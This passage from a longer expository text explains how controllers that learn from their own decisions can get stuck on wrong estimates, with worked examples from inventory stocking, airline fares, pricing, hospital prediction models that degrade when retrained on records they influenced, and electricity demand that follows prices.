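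The program makes two mistakes. It treats sales on sold-out days as the full demand, and it stocks the average, which is too little for busy days. Marking the sold-out days in the log would expose the problem, because a stock of 8 sells out every day, but it would not show how much demand is missing. If the stock has never exceeded 10, a daily demand of 8 or 12 produces the same log as a daily demand of 8 or 30. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* summarises work by Hssaine and Sinclair (2026), who studied demand patterns that differ only above the largest past stock. In that case, the owners face a possible loss that no amount of such data can remove. A stock of 12 would still sell out on busy days, so the owners would need 13 units, with one left over, to see that demand had stopped at 12.

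Deciding whether to order 13 units is a small dual-control problem. Suppose each sale earns $3 and each unsold unit loses $1. The owners, who now stock 8 units, think there is a 90% chance that demand is always 8 and a 10% chance that it is 12 on half of all days and 8 on the rest. If demand is always 8, stocking 13 units for one day leaves five unsold and costs $5. If demand is sometimes 12, the one-day test earns $3 more than usual on average and has a 50% chance of revealing the higher demand. The owners could then stock 12 units and earn an average of $4 a day more than before.

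The test therefore costs $4.20 on average and raises expected earnings by $0.20 for each day that follows. It pays for itself after 21 days, so it is worthwhile for soap but not for a calendar that no one will buy next week.

Many retailers never run such tests. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) notes that they often set stock levels from historical sales and then keep the policy fairly stable, without trying to learn from it. Most research on censored demand instead assumes a program that varies its orders to learn about demand.

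Airlines face a related problem called the spiral-down effect. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives conditions under which an airline that learns from its high-fare sales reserves fewer and fewer seats for high-fare passengers. An earlier conference version (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) illustrates the effect with a 100-seat plane and a low fare that is 70% of the high fare.

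On average, 50 customers who want only the low fare arrive first. They are followed by 50 flexible customers, who would pay the high fare but take the low one if they can get it, and then by 50 who buy only high-fare tickets. The airline does best if it reserves 95 seats for the high fare. Its manager wrongly assumes that there are no flexible customers and 75 of each of the other two kinds, and so calculates that it is best to reserve 70.

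Learning from sales makes this error much worse. In ten simulated runs, the manager began with all 100 seats reserved and adjusted the number after each flight according to high-fare sales. With fewer seats reserved, more of the flexible customers bought cheap tickets, and the manager mistook the drop in high-fare sales for weak demand. The number of reserved seats fell to zero, the worst possible value. A full plane earns the equivalent of 98.5 high fares with 95 seats reserved, but only 70 with none.

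Better records would help the warehouse more than the airline. Kleywegt and colleagues considered a manager who can also observe customers arriving after the plane is full. If a flexible customer who would have paid the high fare buys a cheap ticket, that manager still doesn't count the customer as high-fare demand. High-fare demand changes with which tickets are on sale, so even with complete records, the manager needs a model of how customers choose.

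### Prices that confirm a wrong demand curve

A seller can keep charging the wrong price even with complete records and the right kind of model. Suppose a shop charges $10 and sells 100 units a day. The owner believes that daily sales are 200 minus 10 times the price, in which case $10 brings in the most revenue. In reality, sales are 150 minus 5 times the price, which also comes to 100 units at $10. The best price is $15, at which the shop would sell 75 units for $1,125 instead of 100 for $1,000. But at $10, actual sales keep matching the owner's forecast, so the owner sees no reason to try another price.

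*Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2023) uses the term "uninformative price" for a price at which all the candidate demand curves meet. Sales at that price can't show which curve is right, so the seller must charge a different price to find out, and loses revenue by doing so if the current price is already the best one. Building on earlier work, the paper constructs a case in which every pricing policy loses revenue, whether from testing prices or from not knowing the curve, and the total loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of selling periods.

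Economists call it incomplete learning when estimates settle on a wrong value. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) warns that this can happen to an electricity utility that repeatedly estimates how customers respond to prices and then sets whichever price looks best.

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, measured how often a controller gets stuck on a wrong estimate in a simple simulation. A program had to estimate the number 2.5 from outcomes equal to 2.5 times its decision plus noise. It always set its next decision to its current estimate minus 1. If the estimate fell to 1, the decision was 0 and the outcome was pure noise, so the estimate stayed at 1. The estimate settled at 1 in 20% of 2,000 runs, and none of those runs recovered when they were made three times as long.

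In that simulation only one number was unknown and only one decision was uninformative. A seller who has to learn both the level of demand and its sensitivity to price faces a harder problem, because sales at a single price cannot separate the two. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) proved in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that such a seller generally never finds the true demand curve, even with the correct type of model and flawless statistical reasoning. Their main condition is that the price responds smoothly to the seller's estimates, including to changes in those estimates that sales at the current price cannot confirm or refute.

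Learning slows itself down because the price settles as the estimates do, and each small change in price provides less new information than the one before. Two sellers who start with identical beliefs can end up with opposite errors because of luck in their early sales. The result also covers AI agents that take over a recurring decision and maximise the payoff of each period separately. Kaji and colleagues mention an exception for rules that keep the predicted outcome at a fixed target, under which complete learning can be likely.

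*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), a companion paper by the same economists, proves that planning ahead and paying for experiments does not guarantee that a seller avoids the trap if the seller values future profits even slightly less than present ones. In the shop owner's case, if the owner's curve is right, moving the price by *d* dollars from $10 costs 10*d*² dollars in daily revenue. The information gained about the slope also grows with *d*², so smaller experiments don't make the information cheaper. Once the owner is fairly confident, more information is worth too little to justify the price variation that complete learning requires. The best plan therefore stops experimenting too early to guarantee that the owner learns the true slope, and the owner can know this in advance.

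So a lasting error does not necessarily mean that the controller was badly designed. But the proof covers only the decision maker's own payoff. Customers or patients harmed by an error may have good reason to want more experiments than the decision maker would choose.

### When real systems escape

In all these traps, the controller gets information only through its own decisions. Kaji and colleagues say that outside data, compulsory experiments, competitors' actions and naturally occurring variation could change their conclusion. For the warehouse, the most useful outside data would be a record of lost sales, such as back-orders or requests from customers who found the shelf empty.

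In Keskin and Zeevi's simulation, small variations in the program's decisions can prevent incomplete learning, but similar variations in the unknown number, caused by outside shocks, are less reliable. When that number moved back and forth between 2.5 and 4.5, the program still got stuck in 20% of runs. When it followed a random walk, which kept bringing it back near the trap, the share rose to about 45%. Only a steady drift away from the trap helped, with more than 96% of runs tracking the changing number.

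The same is true of stock. If a supplier delivers 16 units by mistake, the warehouse can discover its busy days. But if demand on those days jumps from 12 to 30 while the stock is 8, the log still shows 8 sales. This is a problem for programs that restart learning whenever they detect a change in demand. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) points out that sales data contain no information about the distribution of demand above the order level, so the usual test for such changes has to be modified.

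Changes of policy help in the same way as switching between two regulators. A new manager, a promotion or a software update may change a shop's prices or stock levels, and comparing the records from before and after can separate effects that were mixed together. This works only if the change was unrelated to demand. If the shop raises prices whenever it expects a busy week, its records will make customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

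A program can also create variation by discarding old observations. Keskin and Zeevi proved that estimating from a limited number of recent observations, with the number chosen adaptively, prevents incomplete learning without planned experiments. When recent decisions have been almost uninformative, an estimate based on them alone fluctuates widely, which moves the program away from those decisions. Such fluctuations may be acceptable in prices, but they resemble the bursts that engineers try to prevent in machines.

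*Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) studies a method for businesses that must order stock before they know demand. In each period the program picks one demand model at random, favouring those that best fit the records, and orders the amount that would be best if that model were correct. While much is still uncertain, it sometimes picks a model with high demand and places a large order, which reveals sales that a smaller order would have missed. As evidence accumulates, the picks become more alike and the program experiments less. The paper proves limits on the total loss from learning this way, but they do not rule out a single very harmful experiment, which matters more in a hospital or a power station than in a warehouse.

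Safe exploration means restricting experiments to actions that are unlikely to cause serious harm. But judging the harm requires a model, which may be the false one. In the example with the hidden 0.4, a gain of 5 is ideal according to the false model, but the real system becomes unstable at gains above 3.8. Raising the gain in small steps offers some protection. If the owners first raise it from 1 to 1.5, the false model predicts that each time step will multiply the state by 0.35, but the records will show 0.15. Owners who check each prediction before raising the gain again can discover the error before the system becomes unstable.

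## Simulations of hospital prediction models

A hospital that retrains an alarm on its own records faces much the same problem as a warehouse that relies on its sales log. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated how much such retraining could damage a model. The simulations used data on 130,000 critical-care admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York. The models used vital signs, laboratory tests and similar data to predict which patients would die or develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

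Vaid and colleagues simulated responses to a model's alarms without showing any predictions to real doctors. When the model correctly flagged a patient who later died, the simulation sometimes changed the record from death to survival, as if staff had acted on the alarm and saved the patient. They varied the share of correct alarms that averted the outcome from 5% to 75%, and compared the results with a share of zero, at which the model has no influence on the records.

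### Retraining on altered records

To simulate retraining, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten equal periods. They trained a model to predict deaths, simulated its use in the next period, retrained it on the records this use had altered, and repeated these steps through the last period. After each retraining they set the alarm's cut-off to catch 90% of recorded deaths, so a worse model would produce more false alarms.

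A single retraining made the model worse even when only 5% of correct alarms averted a death. Specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, was 27%, compared with 44% for a model trained on unaltered records. The AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who dies above a random one who survives, was 0.74 instead of 0.82. Performance roughly stabilised at a worse level after two or three retrainings.

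The final version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a summary from the American College of Physicians, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, in relative terms, after one retraining. The preprint's main example, a drop from 44% to 27%, is a relative loss of 39%, which is the top of the published range.

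### How much of the loss comes from neglect

The simulation also altered records in the other direction, changing the outcome from survival to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated low-risk. This represented staff neglecting people with reassuring scores. The 1% rate stayed the same however many alarms succeeded, and it applies to all the retraining results above. The comparison model influenced no one, so its records presumably included no such deaths.

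As a rough calculation, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. The alarm catches 90 of them and stays silent for 396 (44%) of the 900 who would survive. If 5% of the correct alarms save the patient, the records contain four or five fewer deaths. If 1% of the 396 die from neglect, that adds about four deaths.

The two changes are similar in size but affect the alarm differently. The averted deaths were among patients the alarm already caught, so removing them hardly moves the cut-off. The added deaths are all among neglected patients with low scores, so the alarm now misses 14 deaths instead of 10, and the cut-off has to fall until the alarm catches 90% of deaths again. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the averted deaths alone lower specificity from 44% to 43%, and the added deaths alone lower it to about 37%.

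This calculation keeps the model's ranking of patients fixed, so it can't account for the whole drop to 27%. But it suggests that the neglect rule may do more damage than the successful alarms. The rule's share of the damage would be even larger where deaths are rarer, because there would be more survivors to neglect and fewer deaths to avert.

The preprint's averages over all retrainings fit this explanation. Specificity was 60% with no influence, 48% when 5% of correct alarms succeeded, and 41% when half of them did. It therefore fell 12 points between no influence and 5% success, but only 7 more between 5% and 50%. A fixed source of error would produce this pattern, but so would an effect of averted deaths that soon levels off. The averages don't fit the preprint's statement that the loss is directly proportional to the model's use and usefulness.

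Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even with "no or minimal consideration of neglect", but they give no separate figures for retraining without neglect in their main text. They criticise Adam, Chang and colleagues' *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020) for assuming unrealistic levels of neglect. Their own figure of 1% may be realistic, but they assumed it rather than measuring it on a ward.

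### Later models and simultaneous models

An alarm can also affect a model built years later to predict a different outcome. Of the 1,074 deaths in the Mount Sinai training data, 404 followed an acute kidney injury within 72 hours. If a kidney alarm prevents the injury, it may also prevent the death, and a later mortality model is then trained on the record of a very sick patient who survived.

When 5% of the correct kidney alarms succeeded, 18 deaths became survivals, and the new mortality model's specificity was 58% instead of 63%. When half succeeded, 185 deaths became survivals and specificity was 54%. The largest drop in AUC was from 0.86 to 0.83. The published specificity losses of 8% to 15% match the preprint here. A drop of five percentage points in specificity is surprising when only 18 of 1,074 deaths were changed. The main text gives no margins of error, so some of that drop may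 be due to chance.

Two models running at once can interfere with each other more directly. If staff act on a kidney alarm, the patient's condition changes, and a mortality prediction made an hour earlier no longer reflects it. Vaid and colleagues counted such a prediction as invalid. When staff acted on 10% of correct alarms, 118 of the kidney predictions and 141 of the mortality predictions became invalid, out of a total of 23,053. At 75%, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962. The share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. Part of this loss follows from the definition, because an outdated prediction counts as a failure even if it comes true.

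Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment, although Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* acknowledges that collecting fresh data for this can be costly or impractical. The researchers also tested two repairs for the altered records. One added a marker to the data of patients for whom staff had acted on a prediction, and the other removed those patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance. Retrained models relied too heavily on the marker, and removing patients left even fewer examples of the rare outcome. Both repairs require a log of the predictions staff acted on, and Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to start keeping one immediately.

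### Accurate models that harm patients

All these figures describe the accuracy of models, which can fall because patients do better or rise because they do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The centre decides to treat only those who will live at least six months according to a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now treats patients who won't benefit and withholds treatment from those who would.

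Suppose the two groups are equally large. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without. While everyone gets radiotherapy, the model has an AUC of 0.60. When the centre starts following the model, survival in the fast-growing group halves, which widens the gap between the groups and raises the AUC to 0.71. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would think the model had improved.

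Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before. They proved when each occurs in a simple setting, where a single yes-or-no feature divides patients into two groups and the mix of patients stays constant. Doctors in this setting treat either everyone or no one before deployment, and only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome afterwards.

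If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the model is always self-fulfilling, whether its original AUC was high or low. If the treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the AUC always falls. To know whether patients benefited, one also has to know whether the outcome is desirable and what doctors did before:

| Predicted outcome | Treatment before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
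|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Desirable, such as survival | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row. Patients with a good outlook get the same treatment as before, so the AUC can rise only if the other patients do worse.

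In numerical experiments limited to treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose, some by more than 0.1, at ordinary treatment effects. Doctors do sometimes ration treatment this way, by withholding it from patients with a poor outlook. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare such patients treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

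The mathematics can't show how many hospital models cause this kind of harm. The table also assumes that a ward used to treat either all of its patients or none of them, which is true of few wards. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking a model that a hospital has already adopted without a proper evaluation.

### Successful models that look inaccurate

The sepsis alarm of Balcarcel and colleagues belongs in the bottom row. Suppose staff acting on the alarm reduce crises among the 100 high-risk patients from 60 to 20, while 10 of 100 low-risk patients have a crisis either way. The alarm's AUC then falls from 0.77 to 0.60. A hospital choosing between this alarm and the radiotherapy model by AUC alone would wrongly keep the radiotherapy model.

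Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the models linked to the most effective treatments may end up with the lowest measured accuracy, and that staff may then stop trusting them. They suggest recording how consistently staff follow a model's advice. If accuracy drops while staff follow the advice closely, the drop may be a sign of success. This is useful evidence but not proof, because a bad model can also lose accuracy under those conditions.

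Their ECMO model has the opposite problem. Patients with a low predicted chance of survival don't receive the treatment, so the model's predictions continue to come true even if the treatment improves. Better machines might save transplant patients who would have died ten years earlier, but no record will show this while the model excludes them. Balcarcel and colleagues trace the error to an assumption that patients at high risk of death have little to gain. Treatment is futile for some of these patients, but others may benefit greatly.

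Checking calibration would reveal a change in both the radiotherapy and the sepsis examples, but not which change was harmful and which was helpful. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive, and the sepsis alarm's estimate is now three times too high.

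In their two-group setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it did not change outcomes. Each group's prediction must match its outcome rate both before and after deployment, so the two rates must be equal. Either the group's treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. When many kinds of patients share a score, gains for some could offset losses for others, so good calibration on a real ward would not rule out harm.

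Retraining removes even this warning, because it fits the predictions to the new rates. The retrained ECMO model is perfectly calibrated. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from American and European drug regulators still focuses on monitoring predictive performance. They would prefer trials that randomly give some caregivers access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

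### Retraining when nobody acts on the predictions

Retraining works much better if the model has not influenced the data it is retrained on. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used records of 589,310 visits to an emergency department in Perth, Western Australia. Their model predicted whether a patient would need a bed, using information available at triage, the first assessment on arrival. They trained it on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023.

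Without retraining, the model had an average AUC of 0.875, and its daily forecast of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 beds. Retraining every three months and every six months worked about equally well, raising the AUC to about 0.89 and reducing the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds. The bed error still grew over the six years, possibly because each retraining used all past records, so recent changes carried little weight. Performance was worst in the first quarter of 2022, during the region's first major wave of COVID-19.

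Williams and colleagues ran the model on past records, so its forecasts did not influence any admissions. The changes came from outside the model, as the patient population became slightly older, returned more often and arrived with different complaints. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, by contrast, shuffling admission dates to account for outside changes made little difference, which suggests that the altered outcomes caused most of the loss in performance.

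The two results are compatible, and a hospital may face both situations at once. If managers in Perth used the forecasts to decide how many beds to open, doctors might admit borderline patients more readily on days with spare beds. The forecasts would then influence the admissions used to train the next version, which might reduce the benefit of retraining.

### Prediction under intervention

Retraining a hospital's model can therefore damage it, but without retraining it can become outdated. An ordinary model estimates a patient's risk under whatever care similar patients received in the past. One proposed solution is prediction under intervention, which estimates the risk under each treatment option. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that any model meant to guide treatment should do this.

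For a high-risk sepsis patient, such a model would predict a 60% risk of a crisis without the extra treatment and a 20% risk with it. The alarm changes how many patients get the treatment, but it doesn't change either risk. If 20 of 100 treated patients have a crisis, the result matches the 20% prediction instead of seeming to refute a 60% one. Staff can also see how much the treatment is likely to help, which a single risk score doesn't show.

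It is hard to get these two numbers from ordinary records, because doctors choose whom to treat. One shortcut is to include the treatment as an input to the model and switch it on and off. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, the model gives a five-year risk of 15% if she takes blood pressure medication and 11% if she doesn't. The risk is higher with medication because people who take it are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but is not an input to the model. The difference is therefore not a reason for her to stop taking it.

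A small example shows how statisticians can correct this. Suppose 100 people have been diagnosed with high blood pressure, and 80 of them take a drug that lowers their risk of illness from 20% to 16%. Another 100 have no diagnosis, and 20 of them take the drug, which lowers their risk from 5% to 4%. Overall, 13.6% of the people on the drug become ill, compared with 8% of the others, so the drug looks harmful. As in the correction for police patrols, statisticians give more weight to the cases that the selection made rare. Each person's weight is one divided by the chance that someone with the same diagnosis status would get the same treatment. People with and without a diagnosis then count equally, and the risk is 10% with the drug and 12.5% without it.

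Training only on untreated patients does not avoid the problem. In the PREDICT example, it would probably give the same misleading 11%, because untreated people are healthier to begin with. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict ECMO outcomes. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although 11 explicitly aimed to help decide who should receive it. The marker and the removal of patients that Vaid and colleagues tested resemble these two shortcuts, which may partly explain why they fell short.

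Ignoring treatment altogether can be more dangerous. One pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as unlikely to die, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. If doctors had used this prediction to send such patients home, the patients would have lost the care that had kept the predicted risk low.

The correction for blood pressure medication works only if the records include the diagnosis. More generally, the hospital needs data on everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, along with the dates treatment started and stopped. It must also measure the predictors before treatment begins, because later measurements may reflect the treatment's effects. In a British study of COVID-19 deaths, for example, the model gave smokers a lower risk of death than non-smokers, probably in part because it separately accounted for lung diseases that smoking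 causes. Policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of protective measures as a result.

Random assignment in a clinical trial keeps doctors' choices from determining which patients get which treatment. But trials are often too small to estimate risks reliably for many kinds of patients, and they exclude many of the people a hospital treats. Some patients also stop taking their treatment during a trial, and researchers then have to make the same corrections as they would for ordinary records.

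Large medical databases can provide the sample sizes that trials lack. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied models that predict risk under intervention to the British health records of 4 million people. The models' risk estimates stay consistent over repeated visits. In the better model, predicted and observed risks differed by about 0.1 percentage points on average, but this comparison can't confirm the predictions for treatments that people didn't get. The method also requires knowing which factors cause which, and it assumes that two interventions with the same effect on a risk factor, such as blood pressure, have the same effect on the outcome.

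Even a correct model becomes harder to update once staff rely on it. If they treat every high-risk sepsis patient, the hospital can use the new records to confirm the 20% figure for treated patients, but not to check the 60% figure for untreated patients, because there are none. The same problem arises with a controller that always reacts in the same way. To check the 60% figure, the hospital needs older records, cases in which doctors departed from the model's advice and wrote down why, or a holdout set, which is a group of cases for which it withholds the model's output.

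## Simulations of electricity demand that follows prices

Thousands of controllers on an electricity grid can act in the same hour, and the danger to the grid depends on their total demand.

When households use electricity for separate reasons, their total demand varies little. In the model of Han and colleagues, a household uses 0.5 kilowatts on average, and its demand typically differs from that by about 42%. If households are independent, high demand in some homes offsets low demand in others. The relative variation of the total is then 42% divided by the square root of the number of households, or about 0.4% for 10,000 households. Real households also share daily habits, such as cooking in the evening, but grid operators can predict their effect on demand.

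The smoothing disappears when the controllers in all these homes respond to the same signal. Under real-time pricing, that signal is the retail price, which follows the wholesale market, often hourly.

### Batteries that fill at the same time

Each household in the model has a battery and a controller. Every hour, the controller compares the market price with an "acceptable price" that depends on how full the battery is. In one example, the acceptable price is 40 cents per kilowatt-hour for an empty battery and falls steadily to 20 cents for a full one. If the market price is lower than the acceptable price, the controller buys enough to supply the home and charge the battery at full speed. Otherwise, it runs the home from the battery for as long as the charge lasts. Han and colleagues chose the acceptable prices that gave a single household the lowest average cost. With a large battery,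 these prices cut the cost by more than a factor of four.

They then simulated many households with identical batteries and rules, the same price, and different random demand. Total demand no longer stayed close to its average and was often near zero or near its maximum. With batteries that charge at 2 kilowatts, the maximum is about 2.5 kilowatts per household, five times the average. Without batteries, total demand never reached twice the average. Han and colleagues warn that such peaks could, at worst, help cause a blackout.

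Demand can peak even when the price is not especially low. After a long expensive period, all the batteries are nearly empty and all the controllers will charge them at a fairly high price, so a moderate price drop starts them charging together. This can happen while electricity is still scarce. Beyond a certain size, larger batteries make extreme peaks rarer but higher.

The price in this model is a random series that demand doesn't affect, so the model shows that a shared signal can synchronise controllers without any feedback loop. Ignoring demand's effect on the price is reasonable for one street, which buys too little electricity to change it. But millions of batteries charging at once would raise the price, which would discourage some of the charging.

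### What happens when prices respond

Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, argues that most researchers have exaggerated the danger by leaving out this balancing loop. Of 38 simulation studies of electric vehicles that respond to prices, 34 treated prices as unaffected by charging. Nearly all the studies found new local peaks, and in most the peak at least doubled.

To measure the difference, Hirth simulated a year of electricity use in 100 German homes that share one transformer. Half of the homes got a car with an 11-kilowatt charger and a program that minimised the electricity bill, partly by selling electricity back from the car. The neighbourhood's peak demand rose by 260% when wholesale prices were fixed at their 2025 values, but by only 5% when prices responded to the charging. Peak demand is the average over the busiest 1% of hours, and both percentages are adjusted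 for an 18% increase in the homes' annual electricity use. Without that adjustment, the 5% rise would be about 25%.

In the second simulation, the wholesale price depends on residual load, which is national demand minus wind and solar power. Hirth fitted a steep curve to German prices. Apart from hourly fluctuations that it does not explain, the curve gives a price of €49 per megawatt-hour at 30 gigawatts and €84 at 36. The computer then looks for an equilibrium, a set of prices and charging schedules in which the prices match total demand, including the charging, and no owner can save money by charging at another time.

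Suppose a country's electric vehicles need 12 gigawatt-hours of charge during a four-hour night, and their chargers can deliver all of it in one hour.

| Hour | Residual load before charging | Price before charging | Charging with fixed prices | Charging in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 GW | €49 | 12 GW | 6 GW |
| 2 | 32 GW | €59 | 0 | 4 GW |
| 3 | 34 GW | €71 | 0 | 2 GW |
| 4 | 36 GW | €84 | 0 | 0 |

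With fixed prices, every car charges in the first hour, which raises the load to 42 gigawatts. The price on the curve at that load is €133, but the simulated owners pay €49. In equilibrium, charging spreads out until all four hours have a load of 36 gigawatts and a price of €84.

Smaller price differences also make it less profitable to buy electricity and resell it later. Controllers' decisions then depend more on their owners' driving habits and solar panels, which differ from home to home. Hirth found both effects with home batteries in *The overlooked price feedback* (2026). The average correlation between two batteries' hourly behaviour fell from 0.88 with fixed prices to 0.54 with responsive ones. The local peak rose by 83% with fixed prices and fell by 6% with responsive ones. None of the 18 earlier battery simulations in Hirth's review had let prices respond.

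A simulation can therefore represent every controller correctly and still predict a danger that does not exist, because it leaves out a balancing loop between them. The four earlier vehicle studies that included the loop support this, although some found larger remaining peaks than Hirth did. In one of them, by Lilienkamp and colleagues, the national charging peak was 75% higher with fixed prices than with responsive prices, but even with responsive prices the cars added as much as 40 gigawatts of demand in individual hours.

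### Where the peaks return

Hirth varied the assumptions of the vehicle simulation and found several cases in which a considerable local peak remains:

| Case | Change in peak, fixed prices | Change in peak, responsive prices |
|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | +260% | +5% |
| Cars in only half of the neighbourhoods | +260% | +42% |
| Cars in only a quarter of the neighbourhoods | +260% | +78% |
| Power system planned for 2035 | +264% | +43% |
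| Household demand measured in Zurich | +344% | +41% |
| Single busiest hour instead of busiest 1% | +215% | +18% |

The main simulation assumes even adoption, multiplying the 100 homes by 190,000 identical neighbourhoods to give 9.5 million cars. If the cars are concentrated in fewer neighbourhoods, each of those still has as many cars as before, but the national price responds less.

Hirth's battery paper has a formula for how fast batteries must charge to level out a trough in residual load. On one December night, residual load fell and then rose at about 3.9 gigawatts per hour, forming a V-shaped trough. The national battery fleet needs 76 gigawatt-hours, so to fill the trough to a level line, it must charge at the square root of 3.9 × 76, or about 17 gigawatts, at the lowest point. Each neighbourhood's share is 91 kilowatts. Added to 68 kilowatts of other demand, this makes 159 kilowatts,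 which is below the old peak of 169 kilowatts. The full simulation gave 163 kilowatts.

If only half of the neighbourhoods have batteries, the fleet needs half as much energy, but its charging at the lowest point falls only to about 12 gigawatts. The share of that charging in each neighbourhood with batteries rises to 128 kilowatts, which brings the neighbourhood's total demand to 196 kilowatts, above the old peak.

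The 2035 case has much more wind and solar power, so residual load is low more often. When residual load is 30 gigawatts, another gigawatt of charging raises the price on Hirth's curve by about €5. When it is 5 gigawatts, the price rises by only about 16 cents, which does little to spread out the charging. The homes in Zurich had a more pronounced evening peak than the synthetic homes.

The equilibrium also requires electricity retailers to predict when households will charge their cars. Households usually see a price that the market set the day before, and it doesn't change when they plug in. The price can respond to the charging only if retailers include it in their bids. They have a reason to do so, because a retailer that buys too little for the cheap hours has to pay for the shortfall later. Traders who notice the pattern can also profit by buying in advance. Hirth's simulation assumes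 that the market predicts the response correctly, but Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't.

Even correct prices may not make charging settle into a stable pattern. Once charging has made several hours equally expensive, owners have no reason to choose one over another. If one hour becomes slightly cheaper, every program with the same battery and costs moves its charging there. Retailers who anticipate the move bid more for that hour, which makes it the most expensive, so the programs move again. Hirth acknowledges that charging can keep flipping between hours in this way. The simulation avoids the problem by calculating the equilibrium directly and assuming that households follow it.

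Under some tariffs, prices don't respond to demand because the utility fixes the cheap hours months in advance. In *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (2026), Hirth shows that the fixed-price equations apply to these tariffs, so every battery charges at full power when the cheap period allows it. Five of the six field studies in Hirth's vehicle review found new peaks, mostly under such tariffs.

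### When prices respond too late

Even when prices respond to the market, they can make it unstable if they respond to old information. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a grid operator who knows what electricity costs to produce but not how consumers will react to its price. Every five minutes, the operator forecasts demand and announces a price equal to the cost of producing the last unit needed to meet the forecast. Consumers adjust their use, and the operator bases the next forecast on what they used. The simplest forecast is that demand will stay the same, and some grid operators used variations of this method at the time.

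Suppose producers supply 1% more for every 1% rise in price, while consumers use 0.5% less. If the price is 10% above the level that balances the market, demand is about 5% too low. The operator then sets the price about 5% too low, demand rises to about 2.5% too high, and the market settles. If consumers instead use 1.2% less for every 1% rise in price, the price errors keep growing, from about +10% to −12% to +14%. This is the same overshooting balancing loop as in the one-number retraining example with *s* = −1.2.

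Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market settles if demand is always less sensitive to price than supply, with both sensitivities measured in percentages. Some markets settle without meeting this condition. In one of their examples, demand is up to twice as sensitive as supply by the usual measure, but the market stays stable because part of the demand does not respond to price.

A stable market can still fluctuate widely. The upper limit on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the highest ratio of demand's price sensitivity to supply's. The limit is five times as high when θ is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. Roozbehani and colleagues expected batteries and automatic controllers to raise this ratio by making it easier for consumers to respond to prices.

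Another simulation covered a day with prices that changed every five minutes. With demand that ignores prices cut to 7.5% of its original level and the rest replaced by demand that responds to them, volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing. In a milder case, with different costs and preferences and 70% of the demand that ignores prices still in place, it was 2.3 times as high. Real-time pricing for a small share of consumers is therefore unlikely to destabilise a grid, and a successful small trial is little evidence of what would happen if everyone took part.

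Hirth's vehicles and these consumers are in the same kind of balancing loop. Hirth calculated the point at which supply, demand and price agree, while Roozbehani and colleagues asked whether a market that relies on past demand would reach it. Their consumers react only to the current price and cannot plan a night's charging, so the model doesn't show that Hirth's equilibrium would fail in practice. The consumers also change their use immediately, and Roozbehani and colleagues note that limits on how fast they can do this would help stabilise the market.

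### Forecasting demand that depends on the forecast

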